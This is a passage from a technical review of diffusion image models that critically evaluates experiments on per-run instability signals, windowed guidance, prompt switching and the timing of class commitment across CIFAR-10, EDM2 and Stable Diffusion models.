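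### The same test on Stable Diffusion 3.5

The Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium experiment controls the dose better, because Sakamoto and Sakamoto added noise in two consecutive steps at a time and adjusted its strength so that every window received the same total energy. They used six prompts with five seeds each, for 30 runs of 16 steps. To compute CBD, they tried three random directions at every second step, which takes at least 24 guided evaluations on top of the baseline's 16.

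The Spearman correlation between the ratio and the effect of the noise averaged −0.887 for pixel distance and −0.577 for LPIPS. The Pearson correlation was weaker, averaging −0.470 and −0.230. For the prompt "a mountain shaped like a sleeping lion", the LPIPS rank correlation averaged +0.421, while for the other five prompts it lay between −0.671 and −0.993. Sakamoto and Sakamoto treat the mountain prompt as an outlier, but someone with a new prompt can't know in advance whether it will be one too.

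These settings leave only seven windows per run, so any signal that rises throughout the run will correlate at −1 with any effect that falls throughout it. The correlation for the prompt describing a jellyfish resembling a chandelier was close to this, at −0.993 for both distances.

The ratio is also defined differently for this model. Sakamoto and Sakamoto describe dividing CBD at each step by its value at the end of the run, instead of probing the same state again at low noise. Dividing every value in a run by the same number doesn't change the correlations, so the signal is equivalent to CBD. The negative correlations therefore mean that noise changed the picture most where the update direction was most stable.

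In a separate scan of one prompt and seed, this signal closely follows the noise level. In a flow-matching model, CBD is proportional to 1/t if the denoised estimate hardly responds to the state. Scaling the first window's value of 0.051 by 1/t predicts the next five reported windows, up to step 11, to within 5 per cent. The signal therefore contains little information beyond the sampling time through most of the first half of the run. Two late windows are higher than the 1/t rule predicts, by factors of about 1.4 and 1.9, so any information specific to the run is more likely to be in those windows.

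In the same scan, noise in the first two steps changed the pixels most, by 207.7 compared with 40.2 for steps 25 and 26. The late window had a slightly larger effect on LPIPS, 0.196 against 0.187. Sakamoto and Sakamoto conclude that early noise alters composition, late noise alters perceived appearance, and CBD tracks the effect on appearance. The last claim conflicts with the 30-run study, in which a higher ratio usually went with a lower LPIPS effect. The sampler also has few steps left to remove late noise, so some of the late LPIPS effect could be leftover grain.

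### Which way the signal points

The sign of the relation changes between experiments, even for the same model:

| Experiment | Signal | Correlation with the effect of added noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, seed 42 | Ratio, not inverted | +0.913 (pixels), +0.919 (LPIPS), Pearson |
| CIFAR-10, seeds 0 to 4 | Ratio, not inverted | −0.69 (pixels), −0.70 (LPIPS), Pearson |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 30 runs | CBD relative to the final step | −0.887 (pixels), −0.577 (LPIPS), Spearman |
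| Stable Diffusion 3.5, eight windows of one run | CBD relative to the final step | about −0.9 (pixels), about 0 (LPIPS), Spearman |

In an appendix, Sakamoto and Sakamoto report that noise added at a "CBD peak" in Stable Diffusion 3.5 changes LPIPS more than noise of equal energy added elsewhere, for all six prompts. This agrees with the negative correlations because they locate the peaks on the inverted curve, 1 − TAD, where a peak is a low point of the instability itself. The two results do not fit the description of these peaks as places where the update direction is least stable.

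The appendix gives no figures for the size of the difference. Its comparison windows are random samples from the rest of the run. If TAD is lowest near the start, most of those windows come later, and step number would predict the same result.

On CIFAR-10, the location of the "instability band" also varies. One analysis finds a dip over the first 75 of 250 steps, and another finds a narrow band near 0.7 of the time axis. Sakamoto and Sakamoto later use the band to time classifier guidance and place it at timesteps 30 to 70 out of 1,000, close to the finished image.

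The papers also show that the inverted curve has a similar shape in DiT-XL, EDM2 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. It is low at high noise, higher in between and low again near the end. The raw values differ between models, and each run's curve is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The similar shape after rescaling shows that the measurement is repeatable across models, but only the disturbance tests can show whether it predicts anything.

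### Why early noise can matter most

There is a simple reason why local instability and the final effect of a disturbance may peak at different times. *Score Shocks* describes how a small difference between two deterministic runs grows at each moment, at a rate given by the local slope of the score. The final difference depends on all the growth that is still to come:

final change ≈ initial disturbance × product of the growth factors of all remaining steps

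Suppose that differences grow only between steps 100 and 120. Disturbances at steps 10 and 99 both undergo all of that growth, and a disturbance at step 121 undergoes none. The final effect is therefore high and flat for disturbances before step 100, falls between steps 100 and 120, and stays low afterwards, even though the instability peaks in the middle. For the same reason, the two-point model under a deterministic sampler has no intermediate peak for pushes measured in noise units.

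Sakamoto and Sakamoto added noise at different steps while Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated a picture of a Shiba Inu in front of Mount Fuji. Noise at any point in steps 0 to 11 made the result look like a cartoon. As they moved the noise through steps 12 to 15, the results switched to a cinematic style, and later noise had little effect. When they evaluated the same saved states under a late time label, CBD was very high throughout but peaked around steps 12 to 15. One would expect this pattern if the style settled there, with the peak marking the end of the sensitive period. However, they tested this on a single prompt and judged the results by eye, and they explain the instability of steps 0 to 5 with a different CBD plot.

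### Counting future instability on MNIST

The idea that later growth matters also motivates the "future count", which Sakamoto and Sakamoto tried on a model of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In its general form, the future count of a state is the number of later times at which the network would find that state unstable:

FC(i) = number of j > i for which CBD(x_i, t_j) ≥ τ

They removed the overall trend from the CBD curve and counted how many of the next 12 steps lay well above its median. They also masked out states that were unusually near to or far from the training images, so this version needs access to the training data.

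They picked out four stretches of high count by eye, at timesteps 400–300, 300–250, 200–110 and 70–40, where 0 is the finished digit. They then pushed the model's denoised estimate away from the baseline run's, one stretch at a time. Only the push between 200 and 110 had a clear effect, changing the digit dramatically. The pushes in the two earlier stretches did much less. They did not test the fourth stretch as marked, since the last trial used timesteps 75–50 instead of 70–40.

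That last trial is more informative because it compared the push at 75–50 with one over an equally long stretch outside the flagged regions, at 110–85. The push at 75–50 appeared to have more effect. But the rule acts only when the current estimate is within a fixed distance of a baseline estimate, so the two stretches may not have received the same number of pushes. The evidence comes from a single digit and includes no measured outcomes.

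### Other signals from the state or the trajectory

The most direct alternative is to measure the lasting effect itself. In *The Geometry of Memorization*, Wang (2026) saves the states of a flow-matching run, shifts each one by a tiny amount ε in a random direction and finishes the run from there. The final displacement divided by ε measures how much the rest of the run stretches or shrinks the disturbance. The root-mean-square of this ratio over runs and directions is the finite-time spectral sensitivity, g(t). A value of 1 means stretching and shrinking balance.

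This requires no assumption about how local instability relates to the finished picture, but restarting a 250-step run from every step takes 31,375 network calls. Averaging over directions also hides rare directions that matter. Suppose a disturbance along the direction between two classes grows tenfold, while one along any of the other 3,071 directions shrinks by half. Then g is 0.53, compared with 0.50 if the class direction had shrunk too. Wang used g to detect models that memorise small training sets, not to time interventions. The minimum of g is well below that of a model trained on the full data in these models.

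Stančević and Ambrogioni (2025), in *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion*, study two quantities closer to commitment. One is the pathwise entropy, the uncertainty about the clean example given the current state of one run:

h_t(x_t) = −Σ p(x_0 | x_t) log p(x_0 | x_t)

Using a data set of four points, Stančević and Ambrogioni show that this uncertainty, the entropy h_t, can rise temporarily in an individual run, although it falls on average. Near a choice, some runs have already committed and have low entropy, while others remain undecided and have high entropy, so the variance of h_t across runs peaks. Because finding this peak takes many runs, it cannot identify a sensitive moment in a single run. Stančević and Ambrogioni also report that the peak appears only with the noise schedule that shrinks the data, not with the schedules that keep α at 1.

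Their other quantity is the divergence of the score, the sum of its slopes along every axis. With α = 1, its value at one state is

divergence = −D/σ² + (total variance of the clean images compatible with x) / σ⁴

The first term depends only on the noise level, and subtracting it leaves a measure of what is still undecided. In the two-point model the remainder is 4‖μ‖²q(1 − q)/σ⁴, where q is the probability of finishing at +μ, so for a given noise level it is largest when q = 1/2. A program could estimate the divergence from the same two shifted states that TAD uses. But in a photograph the total variance includes undecided details, such as whiskers and leaves, as well as the class, and the factor 1/σ⁴ brings back a strong trend with step number. Stančević and Ambrogioni average the divergence over runs, assume an exact score, and demonstrate their results on small artificial mixtures.

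For data made of long strings of +1s and −1s, *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026) proposes a cheaper statistic. It multiplies the state x by its denoised estimate m_t(x), entry by entry, adds up the products and subtracts the total expected if every string were equally likely:

T_t(x) = ⟨x, m_t(x)⟩ − d e^(−t)

Here d is the length of the string. If the data have no structure, m_t(x) is e^(−t)x and the statistic is zero. The sampler already computes the estimate, so the statistic requires no further network calls. The paper proves that an approximate score is enough to locate the critical window in the family of distributions it studies, but this theoretical result does not cover trained image generators.

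A predictor can also describe a whole data set rather than a single run. *Spectral Guidance for Flexible and Efficient Control of Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that information fades earlier in the noising process for CIFAR-10 than for CelebA-HQ, a collection of faces. The paper also applies guidance in a sliding window, within 100 timesteps either side of a centre, and reports that the guidance's effectiveness follows the transition in the spectrum. This kind of measurement could set a sensible default for a model, but it is the same for every picture the model makes.

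### Disagreement between the prompted and unprompted predictions

Classifier-free guidance already computes a prompted and an unprompted noise estimate at every step, so the distance between them can be measured during the run without extra model evaluations. *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this distance to stop a model from reproducing a training image.

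For a memorised prompt, the two estimates differ greatly at first and then suddenly converge. In one 50-step run of Stable Diffusion, switching guidance on at timestep 779 or earlier reproduced the training image, while doing so one step later, at 759, produced a new image. In two other runs, the change came near timesteps 800 and 650. Jain and colleagues therefore leave guidance off, track the distance between the estimates, and switch guidance on after that distance passes its first local minimum.

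The rule was tested on a Stable Diffusion 1.4 model fine-tuned with 200 heavily duplicated prompts. Average similarity to training images fell from 0.551 to 0.287. Agreement with the prompt fell slightly, from 0.311 to 0.302 on a standard score, and FID worsened from 106 to 139. On 500 prompts that the original model had memorised, a variant that pushes away from the prompt before the switch lowered average similarity from 0.551 to 0.261. The 95th percentile fell only from 0.926 to 0.868, so some close copies remained.

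These results show that a signal from a single run can usefully time an intervention, but not how much adjusting the timing for each run contributes. Starting guidance later also reduces the total amount of guidance, and for these two sets of prompts Jain and colleagues do not compare their moving switch with a fixed one at the same average delay. In other fine-tuned models, a fixed step, such as timestep 500 for every prompt, was enough.

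The signal also works only for memorised prompts, and only when guidance is off at the start. For pictures that are not memorised, the distance stays low and almost flat, so there is no transition to detect. If guidance is on from the start, the distance for memorised prompts stays high throughout. The program therefore has to identify a memorised prompt first and then withhold guidance to read the signal.

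In ordinary generation, this disagreement may also vary with the step number. *C²FG* (2026) finds that the squared difference between the two scores grows exponentially as sampling proceeds. Jain and colleagues find flat curves, but they compare predicted noise, so the two results need not conflict. The score is the predicted noise divided by −σ, and σ shrinks during sampling, so a constant gap in noise becomes a growing gap in score.

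*Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the two predictions to estimate whether the run so far is more likely under the model without the prompt than under the model with it, and strengthens guidance if so. This estimate resembles the running log-odds from which *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* computes its class entropy, but it applies to one run instead of an average. Of all these signals, it comes closest to measuring whether a run is heading for the requested outcome. However, it responds when a run is drifting away from the prompt, which may not be when a push would have the most effect.

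The following table compares the requirements of the main signals.

| Signal | What it requires | Extra network calls | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-online CBD | A finished baseline run | About 4 per step | Effect of added noise in image models |
| Finite-time spectral sensitivity | Saved states and many restarts | About 125 per step in a 250-step run | Detecting memorising models |
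| Pathwise entropy variance | Probabilities of all clean examples, and many runs | No general method for photographs | Small artificial mixtures |
| Score divergence | An accurate score | About 2 per step if estimated by shifting the state | Small artificial mixtures |
| Prompted–unprompted distance | A memorised prompt, with guidance off at first | None | Avoiding copies of training images |
| Overlap with the denoised estimate | Strings of two symbols | None | Mathematical proof |

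### A fair test of a per-run signal

A convincing test would have to show that a signal predicts more than the average course of a run. Researchers could fix the signal's sign, normalisation, smoothing and thresholds on one set of prompts and seeds, then apply it unchanged to new prompts and, ideally, a new model. For each model, they would also use the first set to compute the average effect of a disturbance at every noise level. The signal would have to predict better than this average curve, which takes no extra network calls once measured and already includes anything that step number can predict.

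A quick version of this test could use the existing CIFAR-10 data to correlate each run's signal with the effects measured in a different run. Five runs give 20 such mismatched pairs. If these correlations are as high as the matched ones, the signal contains no useful information about the individual run. With more runs, researchers could test whether runs with a higher signal at a given step are also more sensitive at that step. The statistical uncertainty would then depend on the number of runs and prompts, not the number of steps.

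Researchers should also control the disturbances. They should apply a disturbance of the same size in every window, and run the test with size measured in noise units and again in absolute units, since the best moment to intervene can depend on the unit. They should reuse the baseline's random numbers after each disturbance and include a disturbance of size zero. A signal meant for use during generation should use only the states reached so far, and any comparison of the computation required should include the baseline run.

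The choice of outcome measure matters most. Pixel distance and LPIPS measure how much an image changes, but an image in which a dog moves to the left may score higher than one in which a volcano replaces the dog. To find out whether a signal marks the moment of commitment, researchers would have to record how often the class or a chosen attribute changes. To test control, they would also have to choose a target in advance.

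## Does guidance confined to a window control the result?

Guidance aims at a particular class, unlike the noise in the last section's tests, where a large effect meant only that the picture changed. If the class is settled within a window, guidance inside that window should produce the requested class almost as often as guidance throughout the run, and the same amount of guidance outside it should have much less effect. Researchers have tested this on two kinds of model. An unconditional model never receives a class label, so guidance alone has to produce the class. A conditional model receives the label at every step and guidance only strengthens the label's effect, so success with one kind of model is weak evidence about the other.

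### Ten guided steps on CIFAR-10

Sakamoto and Sakamoto took the unconditional CIFAR-10 model from their re-noising tests and used classifier guidance to steer it toward airplanes, one of the dataset's ten classes. They applied guidance at all 250 steps, only in the band they had chosen with CBD (timesteps 30 to 70), or only in a comparison band (timesteps 180 to 220). They ran each condition 25 times.

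| Guidance | Guided steps | Classified as airplane | LPIPS from the unguided picture | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4% | 0 | 3.94 |
| Every step | 250 | 100% | 0.637 | 8.80 |
| CBD band | 10 | 96% | 0.600 | 4.02 |
| Comparison band | 11 | 4% | 0.592 | 4.05 |

They repeated the test at guidance strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 5, with 25 runs per setting. At every strength, guidance at all steps produced an airplane in all 25 runs, guidance in the CBD band did so in 24 or 25 (96 to 100 per cent), and guidance in the comparison band did so in one (4 per cent). The 95 per cent intervals are about 80 to 99.9 per cent for 24 airplanes and 0.1 to 20 per cent for one, so chance cannot explain the difference between the bands.

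The successful band comes surprisingly late in the run. The model has 1,000 timesteps, so the run is 93 per cent complete at timestep 70. The sampler visits every fourth timestep, which accounts for the 10 and 11 guided steps. On this model's usual noise schedule, the noise level σ/α falls from about 0.23 to 0.11 over the band, while pixel values range from −1 to 1. A person could already recognise the object in a picture with so little noise. For Biroli and colleagues' images of pandas and seashores at the same resolution, the speciation time corresponds to a noise level of about 3.3.

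The band, steps 232 to 241 of 250, also conflicts with the re-noising tests on the same model. In those tests, noise added near the end hardly changed the finished picture, so Sakamoto and Sakamoto applied guidance when the run was close to its least sensitive.

One possible explanation is that guidance raised the classifier's airplane score without making the pictures look like airplanes to a person. A classifier's gradient can change pixels in this way, and such changes are more likely to remain when little denoising follows. The sampler has 8 steps left to remove them after the CBD band and 45 after the comparison band, so they would produce the same pattern of accuracies. Sakamoto and Sakamoto do not name the classifier that guided the runs or the one that scored the results. If the same network did both, 96 per cent measures how well guidance changed that network's output. An independent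 classifier, or people looking at the pictures, could settle the question.

The LPIPS column may also not support Sakamoto and Sakamoto's conclusion that guidance in the comparison band changed the picture without changing its class. If the guided and unguided runs use the same random numbers, they must be identical until timestep 220, yet the LPIPS of 0.592 is more than three times the effect of adding noise at the very start. Either the conditions used different random numbers, in which case LPIPS compares unrelated pictures, or the guidance was strong enough to damage the pictures. Sakamoto and Sakamoto do not say whether the conditions shared the sampler's noise. Unshared noise would not bias the accuracies, but LPIPS could no longer measure side effects.

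### How late guidance can overrule a settled class

Late guidance can also change the class without fooling anyone. In the two-point model, the gradient of an exact classifier for +μ is

∇ log q = 2α(1 − q)μ / σ²

where q is the probability of finishing at +μ. This push is strongest for runs that are heading for the wrong point, unlike the fixed push considered earlier. At strength 1, it turns the unconditional score into the exact score for the target.

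Suppose guidance acts while the separation s, measured in noise units, rises from s₁ to s₂. Under the stochastic sampler, the log-odds in favour of the target then rise by 2(s₂² − s₁²) on average, whatever the state. A run heading for −μ has average log-odds of −2s₁² when guidance starts, so it leaves the window at

2(s₂² − 2s₁²)

This is positive if s² more than doubles, meaning the noise variance (σ/α)² falls by more than half. A long enough window can therefore reverse an outcome that was already settled.

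The best window depends on how we measure the dose of guidance. If each window lasts until σ/α has halved, guidance starting at s = 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 produces the target in 58, 71, 89 and 99 per cent of runs, so later is better. If each window instead lasts until s² has risen by 1, starting at s² = 0, 1 and 4 gives 77, 69 and 54 per cent, so earlier is better. High accuracy from a late window therefore does not show that the class was still undecided when guidance began.

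The two CIFAR-10 bands contain almost equal numbers of steps, but the noise variance falls about fivefold across the CBD band and by a factor of only 1.7 across the comparison band. In the two-point model, guidance at strength 1 would usually change the class in the CBD band and usually would not in the comparison band, even though neither band is near the original choice. This explains only part of the result, because at strength 2 a fall by a factor of 1.33 would be enough in the model, but guidance in the comparison band failed at every strength up to 5.

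A single comparison band can show that placement matters for these two bands and this procedure, but guidance at other timesteps, such as 70 to 110 or 5 to 30, might work as well as the successful band. Sakamoto and Sakamoto did not test a band in the first three-quarters of the run. A scan over all timesteps with several definitions of dose would locate the best region. Guiding every step except those from 70 to 30 would then show whether guidance in that band is necessary.

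### Steering towards one branch of a cross

A smaller experiment avoids the problem of judging the class. Sakamoto and Sakamoto trained a diffusion model on points along two perpendicular lines and tried to make it generate only points on the vertical line. After each ordinary sampler step, they moved the state a fixed fraction of the horizontal distance towards that line. They did this at all 200 steps in one condition, and only when the state came close to places where CBD was high in another.

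With 2,000 samples per condition, 52.3 per cent of points ended on the vertical line without control, 96.4 per cent with constant control and 86.4 per cent with control only near the high-CBD region, which used an average of 65.5 pushes per run. Control near the high-CBD region raised the share by 34.1 percentage points, which is 77 per cent of the 44.2-point rise under constant control. Sakamoto and Sakamoto say that it recovers 86 per cent of the bias, but that figure is the share of points on the vertical line.

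A third of the pushes produced 77 per cent of the effect, but the number of pushes overstates the saving because pushes vary in size. Each push is proportional to the state's horizontal distance from the vertical line, so constant control keeps pushing points near that line but hardly moves them. The high-CBD region lies between the lines, where the pushes are larger. The total distance moved would be a better measure of dose than the number of pushes.

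The experiment also lacks a comparison condition that applies the same total movement outside the high-CBD region. Without one, the result shows that occasional control can be enough, but not that CBD identifies the best places to apply it. Running this condition in two dimensions would take little compute. It should match the timing of the pushes as well as their total size, because the CBD rule selects both a place and a part of the run.

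### A pulse at the critical noise level

Ambrogioni tested the timing of guidance in the EDM2 model for 64×64 ImageNet images. He gave the model the class label at every step and applied a short, strong pulse of classifier-free guidance around one noise level. The label already steers the model toward the requested class without the pulse, so the experiment measures how much extra guidance strengthens that class.

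Ambrogioni set the critical noise level at the point where the median estimated correlation length peaked in unguided runs of all ten chosen classes. The comparison pulses had the same strength and the same width in σ, but random centres. He generated 40 pictures per class in each condition, 800 in total, and scored them with a classifier built on DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. For almost all classes, the pictures made with critical pulses matched the requested class better on average.

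The random pulses were a weak comparison. Ambrogioni drew their centres uniformly in σ between 0.002 and 80, but the sampler does not spread its steps uniformly in σ. It takes small steps at low noise and large ones at high noise, according to

σ_i^(1/7) = σ_max^(1/7) + [i/(N − 1)] (σ_min^(1/7) − σ_max^(1/7))

for steps i = 0 to N − 1. The formula gives the following shares:

| Noise level σ | Share of sampler steps | Chance that a random pulse is centred there |
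|---|---|---|
| Above 40 | 12% | 50% |
| 5 to 40 | 30% | 44% |
| 1 to 5 | 18% | 5% |
| Below 1 | 40% | 1% |

Half the random pulses were therefore centred in the first eighth of the run. Pulses there also covered fewer steps, because the gap between steps is proportional to σ^(6/7). A pulse of a given width covers about six times as many steps at σ = 5 as at σ = 40. With 64 steps, neighbouring noise levels near σ = 40 are about 3.8 apart, so a pulse two units wide would contain a sampler step only about half the time and would otherwise have no effect.

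Even infinitely fine steps would not make the doses equal. In EDM2, the guidance added over a small interval dσ is proportional to dσ/σ times the difference between the conditional and unconditional estimates, so a pulse near σ = 40 has an eighth of the weight of a pulse of the same width near σ = 5. Ambrogioni acknowledges that equal width does not ensure equal exposure, and that the comparison does not separate critical softening from other effects of timing.

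The experiment therefore shows that a pulse at the chosen noise level usually works better than one drawn by this random rule. The comparison would be fairer if the random centres were chosen uniformly among sampler steps and each pulse guided the same number of steps. A scan across noise levels would be better still, because a critical pulse could outperform the average random pulse without being near the optimum.

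### Guidance in the middle of the run

The most extensive measurements concern picture quality. Before the CBD and pulse experiments, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues published *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (2024). They applied classifier-free guidance only between two noise levels and used the ordinary conditional prediction, w = 1, outside that interval. They searched over the guidance scale and both ends of the interval for EDM2 models that generate ImageNet pictures 512 pixels across in 32 deterministic steps.

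They used FID and FD-DINOv2, a similar distance that compares pictures using DINOv2 features. Lower scores are better for both. In the table, the extra dose is the guidance scale minus 1, multiplied by the number of guided steps.

| Model and measure | Best interval, as share of run completed | Scale, interval / full | Extra dose, interval / full | Score, interval / full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, FID | 47–69% | 2.1 / 1.4 | 7.7 / 12.8 | 1.68 / 2.23 |
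| EDM2-S, FD-DINOv2 | 41–63% | 3.2 / 1.9 | 15.4 / 28.8 | 46.25 / 52.32 |
| EDM2-XXL, FID | 53–72% | 2.0 / 1.2 | 6.0 / 6.4 | 1.40 / 1.81 |
| EDM2-XXL, FD-DINOv2 | 41–63% | 2.9 / 1.7 | 13.3 / 22.4 | 29.16 / 33.09 |

For the larger model, EDM2-XXL, the two best settings for FID have almost the same extra dose, but concentrating it in six steps in the middle lowered FID from 1.81 to 1.40. This is good evidence that placement matters for FID, although this measure of dose ignores how far apart the conditional and unconditional predictions are at each step. Some improvement was guaranteed because the search included guidance at every step. The size of the improvement is more informative, as is the improvement in another type of model, DiT-XL/2, where FID fell from 3.04 to 2.40 with guidance at 75 of 250 steps.

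Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that guidance at high noise reduced variety, drawing the images for each prompt towards a few "template images". Guidance at low noise had little effect, so they could skip it to save time. The best interval for the smaller model hardly changed when they halved or doubled the number of steps. Varying the guidance scale smoothly within the run worked no better than switching guidance on and off. They note that Sadat and colleagues had earlier obtained rather poor results with a linearly varying scale confined to an interval.

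Early guidance can reduce variety. Suppose the average of all pictures is 0 on some scale, and the requested class has two equally common kinds at 1 and 3. At very high noise, the conditional estimate is close to 2 and the unconditional estimate is close to 0. With w = 6, the guided estimate is 12. Every run then moves far beyond both kinds, and by the time the two kinds become distinguishable, most runs are on the side of 3. The requested class still appears, but the kind at 1 nearly disappears. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found a similar loss in a one-dimensional simulation with exact denoisers, and switching guidance off at high noise restored both kinds.

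They also tried switching guidance on or off at one step at a time. These tests consistently underestimated the harm from guidance, which suggests that the harm builds up over several steps. Adding up single-step effects may therefore poorly predict the effect of a whole window.

### What guidance does before and after speciation

Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, explain mathematically why guidance stops acting. For two equally common points, guidance adds this term to the conditional score:

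2ωα(1 − q)μ / σ²

where ω is the amount by which the guidance scale exceeds 1, and q is now the probability that the state belongs to the requested class. Early in generation q is close to one half, and guidance speeds the run towards its class. After speciation, q is close to 1 for runs in that class, so the conditional and unconditional scores agree and the extra push vanishes.

This differs from the airplane experiment because here the model receives the label from the start. By speciation nearly every run is in the right class, and guidance has nothing left to correct in those runs. An unconditional run may be in the wrong class, where q is close to 0 and the push is strongest. Guidance after commitment can therefore have no effect in this setup but change the class in the airplane experiment.

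Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues then ask why guidance works well in practice even though it produces the wrong distribution in simple examples. They simulated 10,000 runs at each of several guidance strengths, using data in two bell-shaped clusters. In two dimensions, strong guidance moved the generated cluster too far from the other cluster and made it too narrow. In 200 dimensions, both distortions almost disappeared.

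According to their equations, this is because the sampler has longer to correct the distortion from early guidance when there are more dimensions. For clusters of unit variance in d dimensions, speciation happens at t_S = ½ log d. After that, the stochastic sampler shrinks any displacement along the line between the clusters in proportion to e^(−elapsed time). By the end of the run, a displacement left by early guidance has shrunk by a factor of √d, which is about 14 for 200 dimensions and 1.4 for two.

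This protection depends on the fresh noise in the stochastic sampler. Under the exact deterministic sampler, a state one standard deviation from the centre of its cluster stays one standard deviation away as the noise falls, so early distortion remains in the finished sample. The EDM2 experiments of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used a deterministic sampler, which could be one reason early guidance did harm there. It cannot be the only reason, because limiting guidance also helped DiT-XL/2 with a stochastic sampler.

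The theory also treats each class as a single cluster. A real class such as "castle" includes different buildings, viewpoints and weather, and a run fixes these features at different noise levels. Guidance that does not distort whether a run produces a castle or a cheeseburger can still bias which kind of castle it produces. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues propose non-linear forms of guidance, which change its strength without requiring the user to choose a fixed window. They report that these forms reduce the overshoot and the loss of variance in their simulations, and improve picture quality in DiT, EDM2 and text-to-image models without extra computation.

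The same pattern appears in measurements of class entropy. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* uses this entropy to measure how guidance distorts the recovery of class information during a run, and relates the result to earlier findings that guidance has limited effect at both high and low noise. For a conditional model, extra guidance is mostly unnecessary near the end of a run, both in theory and in experiments. At the beginning, guidance is harmless in high dimensions according to the simplest theory, but it reduces variety in experiments.

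### Why the best window depends on the goal

Class accuracy measures only whether each picture belongs to the requested class, so 25 copies of one airplane would have scored 100 per cent in the CIFAR-10 experiment. FID penalises both unrealistic pictures and missing kinds of picture. Researchers can separate these faults with precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real pictures that fall within the model's range. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that limiting guidance to an interval mainly improved recall and hardly changed precision.

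A conditional model's label already helps select the class at high noise. Further guidance at this stage may make the class more certain, but it can also select one kind of picture within that class. In the middle of the run, guidance sharpens features after the model has settled much of the layout. With Stable Diffusion XL, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used guidance only for σ between 0.28 and 5.42, although the sampler starts at 14.61. Raising the guidance scale within this interval made details clearer but left the colours and overall composition unchanged. A user who wants a different composition would therefore have to intervene earlier or use another method.

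In an unconditional model, by contrast, guidance has to choose the class. If it does this before the class is settled, the rest of the run can build a consistent picture around that choice. Changing the class near the end leaves much less time for this, and a high classifier score does not show whether the parts of the picture fit together.

The best window differs even between two measures of overall quality. In both EDM2 models, the best interval was earlier and the best guidance scale was higher for FD-DINOv2 than for FID. The two scores use different image features, so the same errors affect them differently. Tuning a window on one score cannot establish the best time to control a picture in general.

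Another goal is to avoid copying training images, and Jain and colleagues pursue it by delaying guidance. A memorised prompt can draw the early part of a run towards one training image, and they call the region where this happens an attraction basin. Guidance strengthens the pull, and a run guided from the start stays inside the basin throughout. If the program withholds guidance until the run has left the basin, the prompt can still affect the picture without reproducing the original.

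Their result also limits what we can infer from the exact two-point model, where late guidance towards a single training example would pull almost any run back to it, given a long enough window. In Stable Diffusion, delayed guidance often produced a new picture instead. This suggests that the trained network's prompted prediction adapts to the picture that has already formed, so a prompt introduced late doesn't necessarily change what earlier steps determined. The delay reduced copying but worsened FID, so it may suit a user who must avoid copies but would be a poor choice for someone tuning the model only for FID.

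## What do prompt changes and internal edits do before and after commitment?

The guidance experiments kept the target fixed and varied when guidance was applied. A user can also change the target by giving the model one prompt for the early steps and another for the rest. If the subject has settled before the switch, the second prompt should modify it rather than replace it.

Sakamoto and Sakamoto switched between the prompts "a golden retriever running in a meadow" and "a volcanic eruption with lava" during generation in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Every run took 8 steps from the same starting noise, and they made the switch at the steepest part of the inverted CBD curve. Starting with the retriever prompt produced a retriever with lava-like elements, and starting with the volcano prompt produced a volcano with dog-like features.

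This test used one pair of prompts and one switching rule. Sakamoto and Sakamoto compared the pictures with single-prompt runs by LPIPS, which gives no success rate. They could have tried all seven possible switching points in an 8-step run. The subject may have settled well before the switch, in which case switching at any point after it settled would have given the same result. The effect also doesn't depend on CBD. *Conditional Image Generation with Pretrained Generative Model* (2023) used almost the same pair, volcanoes followed by a King Charles spaniel, and found that changing the text for the last 40 per cent of the steps left the original subject in place.

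### How late can a new prompt still work?

Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*. They started each run with a neutral prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and at some step switched to the same prompt with a concept added, such as "old". They then used a vision-language model to check whether the concept was present in the finished picture. They repeated this for every switching step, with 100 seeds per concept, about 800 combinations of concept and context, and five text-to-image models.

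The result is a curve C(τ), the share of runs in which the concept appears when a fraction τ of the run remains. From it they read off τ₅₀ and τ₇₀, the latest switching points at which the concept still appears in 50 and 70 per cent of runs. For accessories, the latest of the human features, the values were:

| Model | τ₅₀ | τ₇₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.41 | 0.53 |
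| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

In Stable Diffusion XL, which took 40 steps, switching the prompt about five steps earlier raised the success rate from 50 to 70 per cent. Physical traits had an earlier deadline (τ₅₀ = 0.69 in Stable Diffusion 3.5). Age and gender generally settled around the middle of the run, while style, weather, season, time of day and colour settled earliest.

These values are deadlines for switching the prompt. They don't show which of the remaining steps produce the change, because the new prompt stays in force until the end. An earlier switch reaches a less settled picture and also gives the prompt more steps in which to act, and the extra steps alone would make C(τ) rise with τ.

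The measured deadline is probably too early for concepts that the model tends to add unasked, such as mountains in a landscape. Sammani and colleagues wanted the concept to be absent before the switch, so they discarded seeds that already showed it. When too few seeds were left, they used guidance to steer the opening steps away from the concept, which makes it harder to add later.

They also found that the two flow-matching models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, stop accepting new concepts earlier in the run than the other three. Different noise schedules do not obviously explain this. Halfway through a run, the noise level σ/α is about 3 on Stable Diffusion 3.5's usual schedule and about 1.6 on Stable Diffusion 2.1's. If both models settled a feature at the same noise level, Stable Diffusion 3.5 would settle it later in its run, the opposite of what they observed. Differences in picture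 size and the compressed representation could still contribute.

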